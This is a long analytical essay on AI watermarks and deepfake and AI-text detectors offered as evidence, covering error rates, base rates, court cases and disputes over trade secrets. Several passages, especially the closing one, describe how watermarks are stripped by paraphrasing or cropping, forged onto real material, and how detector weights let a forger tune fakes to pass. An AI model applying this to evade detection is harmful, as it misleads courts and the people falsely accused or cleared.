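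All 24 of the misses behind SynthID's 80 percent were "uncertain" verdicts, so the detector never declared a marked text to be unmarked. An inconclusive result is useless to the party offering it, but it misleads a jury less than a wrong answer, and a fair error table would count the two separately. Tamim and Khan also found that moving the threshold by 10 percent changed 93.6 percent of SynthID's verdicts, partly because the scores spanned only about 0.07 and a 10 percent shift moves the threshold by 0.05. An expert would still have to justify the exact threshold, because a slightly different one would often have changed the verdict.

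The paraphrasing results are striking but come from few original texts. KGW's 100 paraphrases came from the nine texts it had detected, and Unigram's 41 paraphrases came from five. Repeating the experiment with the same random seed gave identical results, which confirms that the software is consistent but adds no evidence about how it performs on other texts.

The controls matter most for someone wrongly accused. SynthID flagged 5.4 percent of them, including a standard sentence for typing tests, and statistical uncertainty allows a true rate from about 3 to 10 percent. The controls were paraphrases, so this figure does not directly measure how often SynthID flags untouched human writing. Taken at face value, a detector that flags 20 percent of marked texts and 5.4 percent of controls has a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. KGW and Unigram flagged none of 237 controls, but that result is compatible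 with a false positive rate as high as 1.6 percent. A threshold of 4 implies a rate of about 1 in 30,000, and 237 samples are too few to confirm a rate that low.

Paraphrasing an exhibit does not change the detector's score for the original text, which is the evidence. Tamim and Khan get this wrong in their opening courtroom scene, where a defence lawyer paraphrases the prosecution's exhibit, the detector does not flag the new version, and the evidence has "evaporated". Paraphrasing matters when the disputed text has no detectable mark and one side argues that a machine therefore didn't write it.

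Their conclusion that all three methods fail two *Daubert* factors, error rates and controlling standards, is more persuasive, at least for the versions they tested. They also built a 60-point scoring system for courts, but report that it went wrong. It gave Unigram 40 points, enough to be "conditionally" ready for forensic use, even though Unigram missed 25 of the 30 texts it had watermarked. Judges who treat the *Daubert* factors as a checklist could make the same error.

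The models were small, with 1.5 billion and 9 billion parameters, and paraphrasing was the only attack tested. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that Google's production version of SynthID may perform quite differently from the open-source one.

### Larger studies and the developers' own results

SynthID scored better on unaltered text in WaterPark, a much larger 2025 study by Liang and colleagues that Tamim and Khan summarise. WaterPark tested ten watermarking methods against twelve kinds of attack, using three language models and five datasets. SynthID detected 99.8 percent of unaltered watermarked texts, but only 49.8 percent after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2 percent after translation. After a single rewrite by ChatGPT, every method detected fewer than 30 percent.

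The two studies therefore disagree sharply about clean text but agree that rewording seriously weakens detection. WaterPark also found that KGW's detection rate under the same attack was 85.8 percent with one language model and 33.4 percent with another. One likely reason is that some models put more of the probability on a single next word, so the green bonus changes the choice less often. A court may therefore learn little about one model from an error rate measured on another, even if both use the same watermark.

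The developers' results are better still, but they come from different tests. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who invented KGW, reported in 2023 that at one common setting, with the same threshold of 4, it caught more than 98 percent of roughly 500 marked texts. Those texts were about 200 tokens long, four times as long as Tamim and Khan's, and nobody had reworded them. Google DeepMind's researchers described SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024 and reported a live trial on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot. They found no sign that the watermark made the answers worse in users' eyes. That matters to a company deciding whether to adopt a watermark, but a defendant would want to know how often the detector flags human writing.

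### The AI companies' own tools

EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, compared the tools that AI companies were offering by the summer of 2026. The three best known work as follows:

| Company | What the tool looks for | Media | A reported limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID watermark and C2PA records | Images, audio, video | Missed a photograph of a screen showing an AI image |
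| OpenAI | SynthID watermark and C2PA records | Still images, audio | Cannot check video, or recognise output made before it adopted watermarks |
| Meta | Its own Content Seal watermark | Images, audio, video | Missed some of its own images after cropping |

Reuters found the fault in Meta's tool in July 2026. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, although heavy cropping could destroy it. People often crop pictures before posting them, so this weakness is more serious than one that takes special software to exploit. It also raises doubts about whether such a watermark is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as California has required since August, though Meta might rely on the exception for technical feasibility.

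Each tool, including TikTok's, recognises only its own company's output, even though OpenAI has adopted Google's watermarking technology. (Nvidia offers a video detector that looks for traces of AI generation and does not need a planted mark.) An image that Google's tool does not flag could therefore still have come from Meta, or from a small developer that has no tool. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, observes that anyone checking for watermarks currently has to try each system in turn. A litigant who reports one negative result should have to say which other tools they tried.

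### Missing marks and misleading ones

A missing mark is weak evidence that something is genuine. The AI system may never have added one, or cropping, compression or paraphrasing may have destroyed it. Older material is a particular problem because, as FEDIL notes, companies need not label content published before the European duty began. SB 1000's author warned that visible labels can lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

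Detecting a mark is usually much stronger evidence than detecting none. Suppose, with invented figures, that detectable marks survive in a quarter of the AI-made images in circulation, and that detectors wrongly report a mark in one out of 1,000 genuine images. Finding a mark then multiplies the odds that an image is AI-made by 250, while finding none reduces those odds by only about a quarter.

But a real AI watermark can end up on material that AI did not make. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how someone can run a real photograph through an AI system that adds a watermark and changes nothing else. A person could do this to discredit an authentic picture of their own misconduct. For text, Tamim and Khan cite research showing that attackers can forge watermarks, and that a model trained on another model's watermarked output can inherit the mark.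 An inherited mark may point to the wrong company's system. Companies keep their detection keys secret partly to make forgery harder.

If another ten genuine images in every 1,000 carried a mark for reasons like these, a detected mark would multiply the odds by about 23 instead of 250. The detector's published false positive rate would not reflect the change, because the detector correctly detects a mark in those ten images.

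Innocent editing may put watermarks in human-written text more often than forgery does. In the writer's case, a colleague at the magazine may have run her article through a grammar tool before it was tested. If the tool used a watermarked model to rewrite her sentences, the detector could correctly find a watermark in an article she had written herself. The first thing to test is the file she originally submitted. If that file also has a watermark, she may have used a similar tool or quoted a chatbot at length, and the court would have to decide whether either counts as machine-written work under her contract.

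California's requirement to record whether an AI system created or altered an image should help with this problem. Companies do not have to disclose a "minor modification", such as cropping, sharpening or a change of colour. Removing a stranger from the background of a photograph is a larger change, so the disclosure would read "altered". A party who relies on that word to call the whole photograph fake should have to show what the system changed, ideally by comparing the photograph with the original.

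## Deepfake and AI-text detectors offered as proof

Many files never had a watermark or provenance record, or have lost it. A party who suspects such a file can run it through a trained detector, a program that estimates from the content alone whether AI produced it. The magazine in the opening example used one on the writer's article. Unlike a watermark check, a trained detector relies on traces that AI systems leave by accident, and these traces change when the systems change.

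### How a detector reaches its score

Developers train a detector on a large collection of examples that they have labelled as real or synthetic. For images, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The program converts a picture into numbers that describe its textures, edges and noise.
2. It uses its current weights to combine those numbers into a score between 0 (real) and 1 (synthetic).
3. It compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.
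4. It repeats this across the whole collection, usually many times, until the scores separate the two groups.
5. The developers test it on examples they held back, and choose a threshold above which it reports a fake.

Training, rather than a person, determines which features the program uses. The program may pick up a real trace of AI generation, such as noise that no camera sensor produces, or an accidental pattern in the collected examples. If every synthetic example were square and no real one was, the program could score perfectly by checking the shape, even on the held-back examples, which came from the same collection. But it would then label a real square photograph in a court file as synthetic.

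A new image generator may leave traces that the detector wasn't built to recognize. Compression discards fine detail that may have held the traces and adds patterns of its own. Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, co-directs a project to build a free detection tool for courts. She explains in The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) that a picture posted on social media will be compressed and has probably lost its metadata. The original may be gone by the time anyone sues. A detector that works well on clean files can therefore do much worse on the copies submitted in court.

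Some text detectors learn from labelled examples in the same way. Others flag text that a language model could easily have predicted. This puts people writing in a second language at a disadvantage, because they tend to use more common words and simpler constructions. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 percent of these essays, but they flagged hardly any by American eighth-graders. Those products are more than three years old, so the percentage should not be applied to current ones. But an error rate measured on native speakers' writing is still a poor guide to how often a detector will be wrong about other people's.

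### Why a score of 97 percent is not a 97 percent chance

Suppose the magazine's detector works as well as can reasonably be expected. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of human-written and machine-written articles, and 97 percent of the test articles that scored 0.97 were machine-written. The odds that one of those articles was machine-written were 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. Since the odds for the whole collection were even, a score of 0.97 multiplies the odds by about 32.

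If only 5 percent of the magazine's submissions are machine-written, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 32 gives odds of about 1.7 to 1, or a 63 percent chance that a machine wrote the article. The same score corresponded to a different probability in the developers' test.

Many detectors are also badly calibrated on unfamiliar material. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) tested an open-source detector called Community Forensics on 2,000 pictures from an OpenAI image generator released after the detector was trained. The detector had been trained on 2.7 million images from more than 4,800 generators. At its normal threshold, it caught 7.5 percent of the new fakes. Its scores did separate the fakes from real photographs, but at a much lower threshold. A low score on one of these fakes would have looked like good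 evidence that the picture was real.

### The base rate

The same difficulty affects a plain yes or no. Take a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 4 percent of real items, and run it on 1,000 exhibits:

| | If 50 are fake | If 300 are fake |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fakes flagged | 45 | 270 |
| Real items flagged | 38 | 28 |
| Chance that a flagged item is fake | 54% | 91% |
| Fakes not flagged | 5 | 30 |
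| Real items not flagged | 912 | 672 |
| Chance that an unflagged item is fake | 0.5% | 4.3% |

With 50 fakes, only slightly more than half of the detector's flags are correct, even though its error rates are the same in both columns. An advocate could truthfully say that the detector catches nine fakes in ten, and a jury would probably take that to mean that nine flags in ten are correct.

A court would find it hard to defend either base rate as the true one. The mix of real and synthetic items in a test set doesn't help, because the testers chose it. Half of Ali's images were synthetic, and other tests use a much larger share.

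The best-known figure on deepfakes in American courts does not give a base rate either. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal judges on behalf of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Of the 931 who responded, 15 said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and ten of those had seen it once. Because the survey counted judges who had seen such an accusation, it cannot show what share of exhibits were challenged or how many were fake.

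It probably undercounts the problem. More than half the judges did not respond, the survey covered no state courts, and it did not ask about text. In Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a Virginia state judge is reported as calling family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. Above all, a judge can only report a fake that somebody questioned. One respondent described a Texas case in which an informant gave the government false recordings, and an innocent person was indicted. The docket of that case contains no ruling on whether the recordings were authentic. The truth came out in court when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. (Nobody has established that AI made the recordings.)

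Some answers suggest the opposite. Researchers could trace the cases of only four of the fifteen judges, and one of those cases was a dispute over a zoomed-in clip of a video already in evidence.

Even a perfect count of fakes among all exhibits might not give the right base rate for challenged exhibits. Parties challenge items they find suspicious, which should raise the share of fakes, but they also challenge genuine items that hurt their case. The most defensible course is to treat the base rate as unknown. An expert could report that a flag multiplies the odds that an exhibit is fake by 22.5 (90 divided by 4) and show the resulting probability for a range of starting odds. The judge or jury would then choose the starting odds based on the other evidence, such as the file's history and who had a chance to alter it.

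They would have to avoid counting the same clue twice. If the editor tested the article because its wording seemed flat and predictable, a detector that measures predictability is partly measuring what the editor already noticed, so its flag adds less evidence than its error rates suggest.

### SLED-1400: people and AI models judging the same pictures

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested the kind of photograph people submit in small civil disputes, such as a picture of a dented car, spoiled food or a receipt. They collected 200 authentic photographs in ten categories. An AI model described each one, and six image generators used the descriptions to make 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The resulting set is called SLED-1400.

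In one study, 136 people without forensic training each viewed ten real and ten synthetic pictures. Four general-purpose AI models that can interpret images and three programs built to detect AI images judged the full set.

| | Real pictures called synthetic | Synthetic pictures missed | Missed from the hardest generator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 35.8% | 34.6% | 51.5% |
| Four AI models, average | 0% | 55.9% | 94.1% |
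| Best of the three specialised detectors | 2.5% or less | 90.8% | 89.0% |

People accepted fake receipts as real and rejected 51 percent of the real ones, often because of creases and crooked text that are normal on thermal paper. The slowest answers were less accurate than the fastest, probably because the hard pictures took longer.

The AI models never labeled a real picture synthetic, so a "synthetic" verdict from one of them would be strong evidence that a picture is fake. A "real" verdict would be very weak evidence, so a litigant who prints out a chatbot's answer that a photograph is genuine has proved almost nothing. When the suspected source is Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the hardest generator to detect, a "real" verdict multiplies the odds that the picture is fake by about 0.94, which barely changes them.

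The lack of false alarms also warrants some caution. The test included only 200 real pictures, so the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 2 percent. The pictures came from public datasets and web searches, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

Raw accuracy understates how well the models did. People scored 64.8 percent and the models averaged 52.1, but people saw equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, while six-sevenths of the models' pictures were synthetic. With the two kinds weighted equally, the models averaged 72 percent. The same imbalance helps explain why the models were less accurate when their stated confidence was higher, since they were usually confident when they called a picture real, and most of the pictures were synthetic.

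The specialised detectors did far worse than a court would expect from their published accuracy. One caught none of the 1,200 fakes. All three are free research tools released years before the generators in the test, and Tan and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for each. Ali's experience with Community Forensics suggests that a different threshold might have improved some of their results. The test shows how quickly a detector can go out of date, but it does not establish how well current commercial products work. Tan and colleagues expected newer models to change the exact figures within weeks.

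A second study found people even less reliable. Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University asked 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall, and legal training made no difference. They too often accepted synthetic images and audio as genuine and dismissed genuine video and text as synthetic.

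With only 28 items, the score depends a good deal on which ones the researchers chose, which may be why it is lower than in SLED-1400. Neither study gave people the testimony and surrounding evidence that a jury would have, but both undermine the idea that a judge can check a doubtful detector result by looking at the exhibit.

### Requiring detectors to agree

Ali, of the Alan Turing Institute in London, proposes requiring a second method to corroborate any finding that material is fake. He compares this to Scots criminal law, under which one witness alone cannot prove a crucial fact.

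To test the idea he collected 2,000 pictures that users of X had posted in April 2026, in the week after OpenAI released the generator GPT-Image-2, and 2,000 real photographs from Flickr. He ran three open-source detectors on all of them. Because of usage limits, he tried a commercial detector from Hive and OpenAI's watermark check on only 400, half of them real:

| Rule for reporting a fake | Fakes caught | Real pictures flagged |
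|---|---:|---:|
| Hive alone | 84% | 0% |
| Any one of the five methods | 98% | 28% |
| At least two | 91.5% | 2% |
| At least three | 69% | 0% |

The fall in false alarms from 28 to 2 percent is measured against a rule few experts would use, which is to report a fake if any one of five tools flags it. Hive alone is the fairer comparison. Requiring two methods caught more fakes than Hive did, but it wrongly flagged four real pictures while Hive flagged none. At least on these pictures, someone accused of forging evidence would have been better off with Hive. Ali also leaves open whether a single detector with a stricter threshold would do as well as a group.

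Corroboration works best when the detectors make different mistakes. Two of the open-source detectors produced nearly all the false alarms on the full set, flagging 16.8 and 5.5 percent of the 2,000 real pictures. If their errors were independent, both would have flagged about 18 of the same pictures, but at least two detectors agreed on 33. An expert who multiplied the two error rates would have understated the risk of a shared false alarm by almost half. In SLED-1400, all four AI models also missed the same picture in 38.8 percent of cases, when independent errors would have produced about 10 percent.

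Hive's result is the most encouraging figure for a commercial product, but the test conditions were favourable. The detector's output listed GPT-Image-2 as the likely source of most of the fakes it caught, which indicates that it had already trained on that generator's images. The real photographs dated from 2004 to early 2014 and differed from the fakes in age, camera and website. A detector could rely partly on those differences to separate the two groups, so photographs from modern phones might be misclassified more often. It is also uncertain whether every picture from X was synthetic, because none had a verified record of its origin.

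*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, a benchmark that Chandra and colleagues published in 2025, used a wider range of material that circulated online in 2024, including video and audio in dozens of languages. On a standard measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real items, the open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. The benchmark's fakes are now about two years old, so it is better evidence of the gap between laboratory and real-world accuracy than of any product's accuracy today.

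Grossman's team has encountered the same gap. Its tool combines the results of several algorithms to judge whether an item is AI-generated. Grossman tried it twice in real situations, and both times the results conflicted too much to be useful. Two attempts are too few to estimate an error rate, but a court that demanded corroboration should expect many cases with no answer.

Brinsa reports that at a meeting of the federal rules committee in October 2026, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said she did not believe any scientific method would be able to detect AI images in future. Her work includes promoting provenance records, the main alternative to detection. Ali's figures show that detectors can still catch many current fakes, but they are little evidence of how well detectors will work on fakes from the next generator.

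### How courts have dealt with suspected fakes

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the best-known American ruling on deepfake evidence, the judge identified the fake without a detector. The plaintiffs in the California housing dispute had submitted a video that appeared to show a real witness testifying. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was monotone and that the blurred face repeated its expressions. She concluded that the video was AI-generated and dismissed the case as a sanction.

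That was a crude fake. The better generators in SLED-1400 fooled people about half the time, so a judge who relies on visible flaws will catch careless forgeries but may accept skilled ones. The judge could also mistake a genuine witness for a fake, because bad compression can blur the witness's face and make their voice sound flat.

Courts do not always consider expert evidence. In *Freedman Normand Friedland v. Cyrulnik* (2023), a case judges identified in the federal survey, a party had an expert report to support its claim that a video was manipulated. The report was late, so the court's order gives little guidance on what such evidence must show.

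Proving that something is fake can be even harder in a criminal case. A New Hampshire jury acquitted an influencer, Jaxen Cole, in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) connects the verdict with the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. The jury may have had other reasons to acquit, but a detector's flag that is right 91 percent of the time would be weak evidence for a conviction on its own.

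The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published guidelines on AI and digital evidence on 20 October 2026, according to *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026). The guidelines are not binding. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that the Council considers commercial deepfake detectors useful for screening but too unreliable to settle whether an item is real. The Council says a party who relies on one should call an expert to explain its method and error rates. It also cautions judges against trusting their own eyes, since the flaws that expose a fake today may soon disappear.

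This guidance seems about right for a flag, given the figures above, but it could go further on negative results. The relevant error rate depends on what a party wants to prove. A false positive is the danger when prosecutors use a detector to discredit a defendant's alibi video. If they instead use a clean result to vouch for their own recording, the danger is a false negative, and an expert would need to give the false negative rate, not only the false positive rate.

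### False claims that real evidence is fake

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it becomes to deny a genuine recording. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026) reports that Canadian litigators expect more deepfakes and more of these denials.

Courts have mostly rejected claims that evidence is fake when nothing supports them. In *State v. Amyda*, the Iowa Supreme Court considered a video of a man sexually abusing a sleeping woman. Brown (2026), in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*, reports that the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated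 this video, and the court upheld the conviction.

Her evidence met the low standard for authenticating the video. It would be weaker against a specific claim of fabrication, because someone with photographs of the room and the tattoo might put both into a fake. The defendant made no such claim.

Two Ontario decisions from 2025 take a similar approach. The International Bar Association's *Authenticating evidence in the age of AI* reports that in *R. v. Medow*, Justice Brock Jones took judicial notice of the spread of deepfakes, accepting it as a fact without requiring proof. He still rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. In *R. v. Cheng*, the court treated possible manipulation as a reason to consider carefully how much weight to give electronic exhibits. The Council's guidance cites both decisions and suggests that a challenge should rest on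 something specific to the file, such as unexplained edits, a missing original or a person with a motive to fabricate it.

American courts can also stop lawyers from casting doubt on evidence without a specific basis. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

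Detectors could weaken this protection by supplying evidence for a false claim. Suppose a litigant runs a genuine but damaging video through ten detectors, each with a false positive rate of 4 percent. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the video is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 percent. The litigant can then present one flag and omit the other nine results. Draft Rule 901(c) would make the proponent prove authenticity once the opponent had offered enough evidence of AI fabrication, and the flag might count heavily toward that threshold. A party who offers a detector's result should have to disclose every detector it tried, every version of the file it submitted, and all the scores.

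Dismissing a challenge too quickly can also harm a person who has good reason to think a recording is fake but cannot afford an expert, especially if the other side holds the original file. The Canadian guidance encourages early disclosure and preservation of files in their original format when a dispute over authenticity is foreseeable. These steps cost far less than a contest between experts and may resolve the question without a detector.

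### Students accused of using AI

Universities and schools make many more decisions about AI-written text than courts do. Their disciplinary panels usually don't have to follow the rules of evidence, and a student may face a detector's score that no one there can explain. Even a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 honestly written essays.

When students sue, judges generally ask whether the school followed a fair process and had a rational basis for its decision. They need not decide whether the detector would be admissible at trial. A ruling for the school is therefore weak evidence that the detector is reliable.

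*Harris v. Adams* (2024) shows how much can depend on evidence besides the detector result. A Massachusetts high school punished a student for using AI on a history project, and his parents asked a federal judge to order the school to undo the penalty while their lawsuit continued. A detector from Turnitin, which sells plagiarism checks to schools, had flagged the work. His teacher had also checked the document's revision history, which showed that he had spent 52 minutes on it, while most classmates had spent seven to nine hours. The work also cited books that did not exist. The judge denied the parents' request, and could have done so on those facts without the detector result.

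The student won in the more recent *Newby v. Adelphi University*. After Turnitin's detector flagged a history essay by Orion Newby, Adelphi, a university in New York, found that he had used AI. A trial judge ruled that the finding lacked a valid basis, set it aside, and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record.

The contrast suggests that the writer in the opening example should produce her drafts, with their dates and revisions, to show how she wrote the article. A clean result from a rival detector would lead to an argument about which program to believe, and neither side could say much about how either one works. The magazine could ask for the same drafts before refusing to pay her. Drafts are not conclusive, since someone can slowly retype a chatbot's answer, but an editor can examine them without access to trade secrets.

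## What a party needs in order to test a trained detector

Drafts and original files can sometimes show who made an exhibit. If none exist, the opponent has to challenge the detector. In disputes over breath testers and DNA programs, opponents usually asked for the source code, but a trained detector's code reveals much less about how the detector behaves.

### Why the code reveals less

Programmers wrote the rules that a breath tester uses to turn a signal into a reading, so an expert can read and check them. The code of a trained detector mostly describes how to multiply an input by the model's weights. Nearly the same code could detect cloned voices or birdsong, depending on the weights. A large model may have hundreds of millions of weights, none labelled with what it does. An engineer could therefore confirm that every calculation is correct without learning that the detector misjudges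 people who stammer.

Code review remains useful for the parts of a detector that people wrote, such as the steps that convert a file before it reaches the model. Andrea Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) cites litigation over unintended acceleration in Toyota Camrys, in which an expert found errors that were apparent only from the source code. But code review does not reveal faults that come from training software on flawed historical data, a risk that EFF, a digital rights group, warned defence lawyers about in 2018.

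A company can also retrain a detector, replacing all its weights, without changing any code. An online detector may therefore behave differently at trial than it did when it scored the exhibit.

| Access to | Fault it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A wrong calculation or an undocumented step | A population on which the model fails |
| Weights | Reliance on an irrelevant feature of the exhibit | How often that reliance causes errors |
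| Description of the training data | Missing or mislabelled kinds of material | Whether the gap affects results |
| Validation data, item by item | A high error rate hidden in an average | Failures on material the testers left out |
| Change and error logs | Known faults, and changes made since validation | Faults that nobody reported |
| Raw score, threshold and earlier runs | A borderline result, or one picked from several | Whether the scores are reliable |
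| The detector, to run one's own samples | Errors on material like the exhibit | Faults the tester did not think to look for |

Change logs can matter even when a company considers the change an improvement. *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin* discloses that Cybergenetics revised part of TrueAllele's calculation in February 2014 because the old version could understate a match by a factor of about ten. A defendant would want to know which version produced his result and which version the validation studies tested.

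Earlier runs can show that a party chose the result it liked best. *Machine Testimony* compares this to photographing an accident from several angles and bringing only the most helpful picture to court. Federal law requires prosecutors to hand over certain earlier statements of their witnesses. Roth suggests a similar duty for machines, though at least two courts have held that computer output is not a "statement" under the existing rule. A record of earlier runs also matters when a person consults an AI system. Written testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules in January 2026 describes *Matter of Weber* (2024), in which a New York court refused to credit an expert's calculations partly because he could not recall what he had typed into Microsoft Copilot.

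Outsiders could sometimes test older software without its code by rebuilding the program. In a post in *Algorithmic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Richard Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, recalls that his colleague Clinton Hughes wrote an open-source copy of the city's Forensic Statistical Tool, using the same calculations, and ran it on the laboratory's validation data. Many answers matched but some did not, which made the lawyers suspect that the official program departed from its published method. A code review later confirmed that it did. Nobody could rebuild a trained detector this way, because a copy trained on different data would have different weights, so a disagreement between the two would prove very little.

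### A detector that fails on cheap phones

In a hypothetical case, a tenant has a recording of her landlord threatening her. The landlord says it is fake, and his lawyer runs it through a cloned-voice detector. The detector gives it a score of 0.86, above the 0.80 threshold, and labels it "synthetic". The detector's maker advertises a false positive rate of 2 percent.

The recording is genuine, but the tenant made it on a cheap phone that discards high frequencies. The developers trained the detector on real speech from audiobooks and broadcasts, while many of their synthetic clips were heavily compressed. The detector therefore learned to treat missing high frequencies as a sign of a cloned voice.

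Reading the code would not uncover this fault, because the program does what its programmers intended. It could uncover a different fault with the same symptom. For example, if the phone stored 8,000 sound samples a second and the program assumed 16,000, the program would analyse the tenant's recording at double speed. An expert with the weights could calculate how each band of frequencies affects the score and notice that the missing bands affect it a great deal. That would raise a suspicion, but it would not measure how often the detector gets such recordings wrong.

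A description of the training data would make the problem easier to find. An expert who read that all the genuine speech came from audiobooks and broadcasts would immediately ask about phone audio. The error log might also help if other customers had complained.

The company's validation results could confirm the suspicion, provided that they list each recording and the device that made it:

| Genuine recordings | Tested | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
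|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Good microphones | 1,900 | 19 | 1% |
| Cheap phones | 100 | 21 | 21% |
| Total | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

The advertised 2 percent false-positive rate is accurate but of little use to the tenant. If the detector catches 90 percent of cloned voices, then at the advertised rate a flag multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by 45 (90 divided by 2). For recordings from cheap phones, assuming the same catch rate, a flag multiplies the odds by only about 4.3. The score of 0.86 also means little if genuine recordings from cheap phones often score that high.

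If the company had never tested cheap phones, the tenant's expert could do it. She could record 60 people reading a script, using the tenant's model of phone and a good microphone at the same time. Suppose the detector flags 12 of the phone recordings and one of the microphone recordings. Since the speakers and words are identical, the phone is the likely cause. The tenant would need permission to use the detector and enough money to pay the expert, but not access to the company's trade secrets.

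It requires someone to suspect the phone, so the training-data description is worth having even though it proves nothing by itself. Real detectors have similar weaknesses. Singh and Devi cite a study in which leading facial recognition systems made more errors on people with darker skin than on people with lighter skin when the photographs were degraded. An average over clear photographs would not reveal this difference.

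### The dispute over trade secrets

Scholars and developers disagree about how much of this a vendor may withhold. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, Wexler argues that criminal courts should recognise no trade-secret privilege. At least twenty-one states have written one into their evidence rules, and courts in many others recognise some version. Wexler would leave vendors with protective orders "and nothing more". Courts already use such orders for sensitive material like witnesses' medical records, and she sees no reason to give a company's software stronger protection. Her argument is especially good on the burden of proof, because a privilege requires the defendant to show why he needs information that only the vendor has seen.

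Wexler also objects to borrowing the privilege from civil cases. In the conclusion of her article, which Boing Boing (2018) reprinted, she points out that civil litigants get much wider discovery, so the same evidence rule can produce different results in a criminal case. A company suing a competitor may have many other ways to learn how a program works, while a criminal defendant may have none.

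Perlin replies that protective orders sometimes fail, citing five civil cases, including *Apple v. Samsung*. He says that courts typically respond only by reimbursing the injured party's legal fees. An expert may also come across valuable engineering that has nothing to do with reliability. These are fair reasons for strict terms but weaker reasons for refusing access altogether, because courts let experts see secret code in lawsuits between direct competitors, where the temptation to misuse it is greater.

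Abolishing the privilege would stop the vendor of a trained detector from refusing to produce relevant records, but it would not make the vendor create records it never kept. A company that never recorded which devices its test speakers used would have no such record to give the tenant.

Roth's approach in *Machine Testimony* does more to address that problem. She proposes letting the opponent use the machine before trial and feed it different assumptions, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert. She thinks this "might be just as important as access to source code". *Meaningful Machine Confrontation* (Welton, 2024) likewise treats access to the machine as one substitute for cross-examination, along with code disclosure, broader discovery and more live testimony. For a trained detector, access to the machine is probably the most valuable of these, because it lets the opponent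 test the weights, the code and the threshold together.

The objection is that a determined opponent can find a few errors in any detector and make a good one look bad. Roth herself worries that jurors might undervalue Google Earth because of speculation or anecdotes about its mistakes. The tenant's expert should therefore have to report every sample she ran, so that a jury that hears about 12 errors also hears that she tested 60 recordings. The landlord should likewise have to report every detector he tried.

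Edward Imwinkelried identified secret code as a source of growing controversy over automated forensics in *Computer Source Code* (2017). In *"AI" (Artificial Intelligence) Evidence* (2025), he advises courts to stop arguing over whether a method counts as AI and ask whether it has a specific characteristic that makes it problematic as evidence. If courts applied this test to disclosure, the access a party receives would depend on the fault she suspects. A disputed calculation would justify asking for the code, while an unusual recording would justify asking for test results on similar recordings. Vendors would not have to hand over everything in every case. But a party who knows almost nothing about a detector may be unable to name the problematic characteristic, so she would need some basic disclosure first.

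Many developers and forensic scientists think that performance testing is enough. Perlin reports more than forty validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them in peer-reviewed journals, and none used the source code. He argues that testing shows what a program does, while reading its code is unlikely to yield anything meaningful. This argument is stronger for trained detectors than for TrueAllele, because a trained detector's code explains little of its behaviour.

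The value of testing, however, depends on who does it and on what material. Perlin co-authored seven of the eight published studies. Roth writes that validation is often done under ideal conditions, while laboratories turn to DNA software for the samples that are too difficult to interpret by hand. In the tenant's case, the average result across 2,000 test recordings was correct, which hid the fault. Khan, a statistician, observes that scientists are unsure how to evaluate findings that depend on software, and that journals increasingly require authors to share their code and data as a minimum. A developer who relies on independent testing should at least let outsiders test the product and give them enough detail to choose relevant samples.

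### Secrets that protect against forgery

Vendors may also want secrecy because some information would help people deceive the detector. Anyone with the key to a KGW-style text watermark can add the mark to human writing or remove it from machine-generated text. Someone with a detector's weights can calculate which small changes to a fake will lower its score fastest, and keep making them until the fake passes. A forger without the weights can also get a fake to pass by submitting many versions and comparing the scores, but this takes longer.

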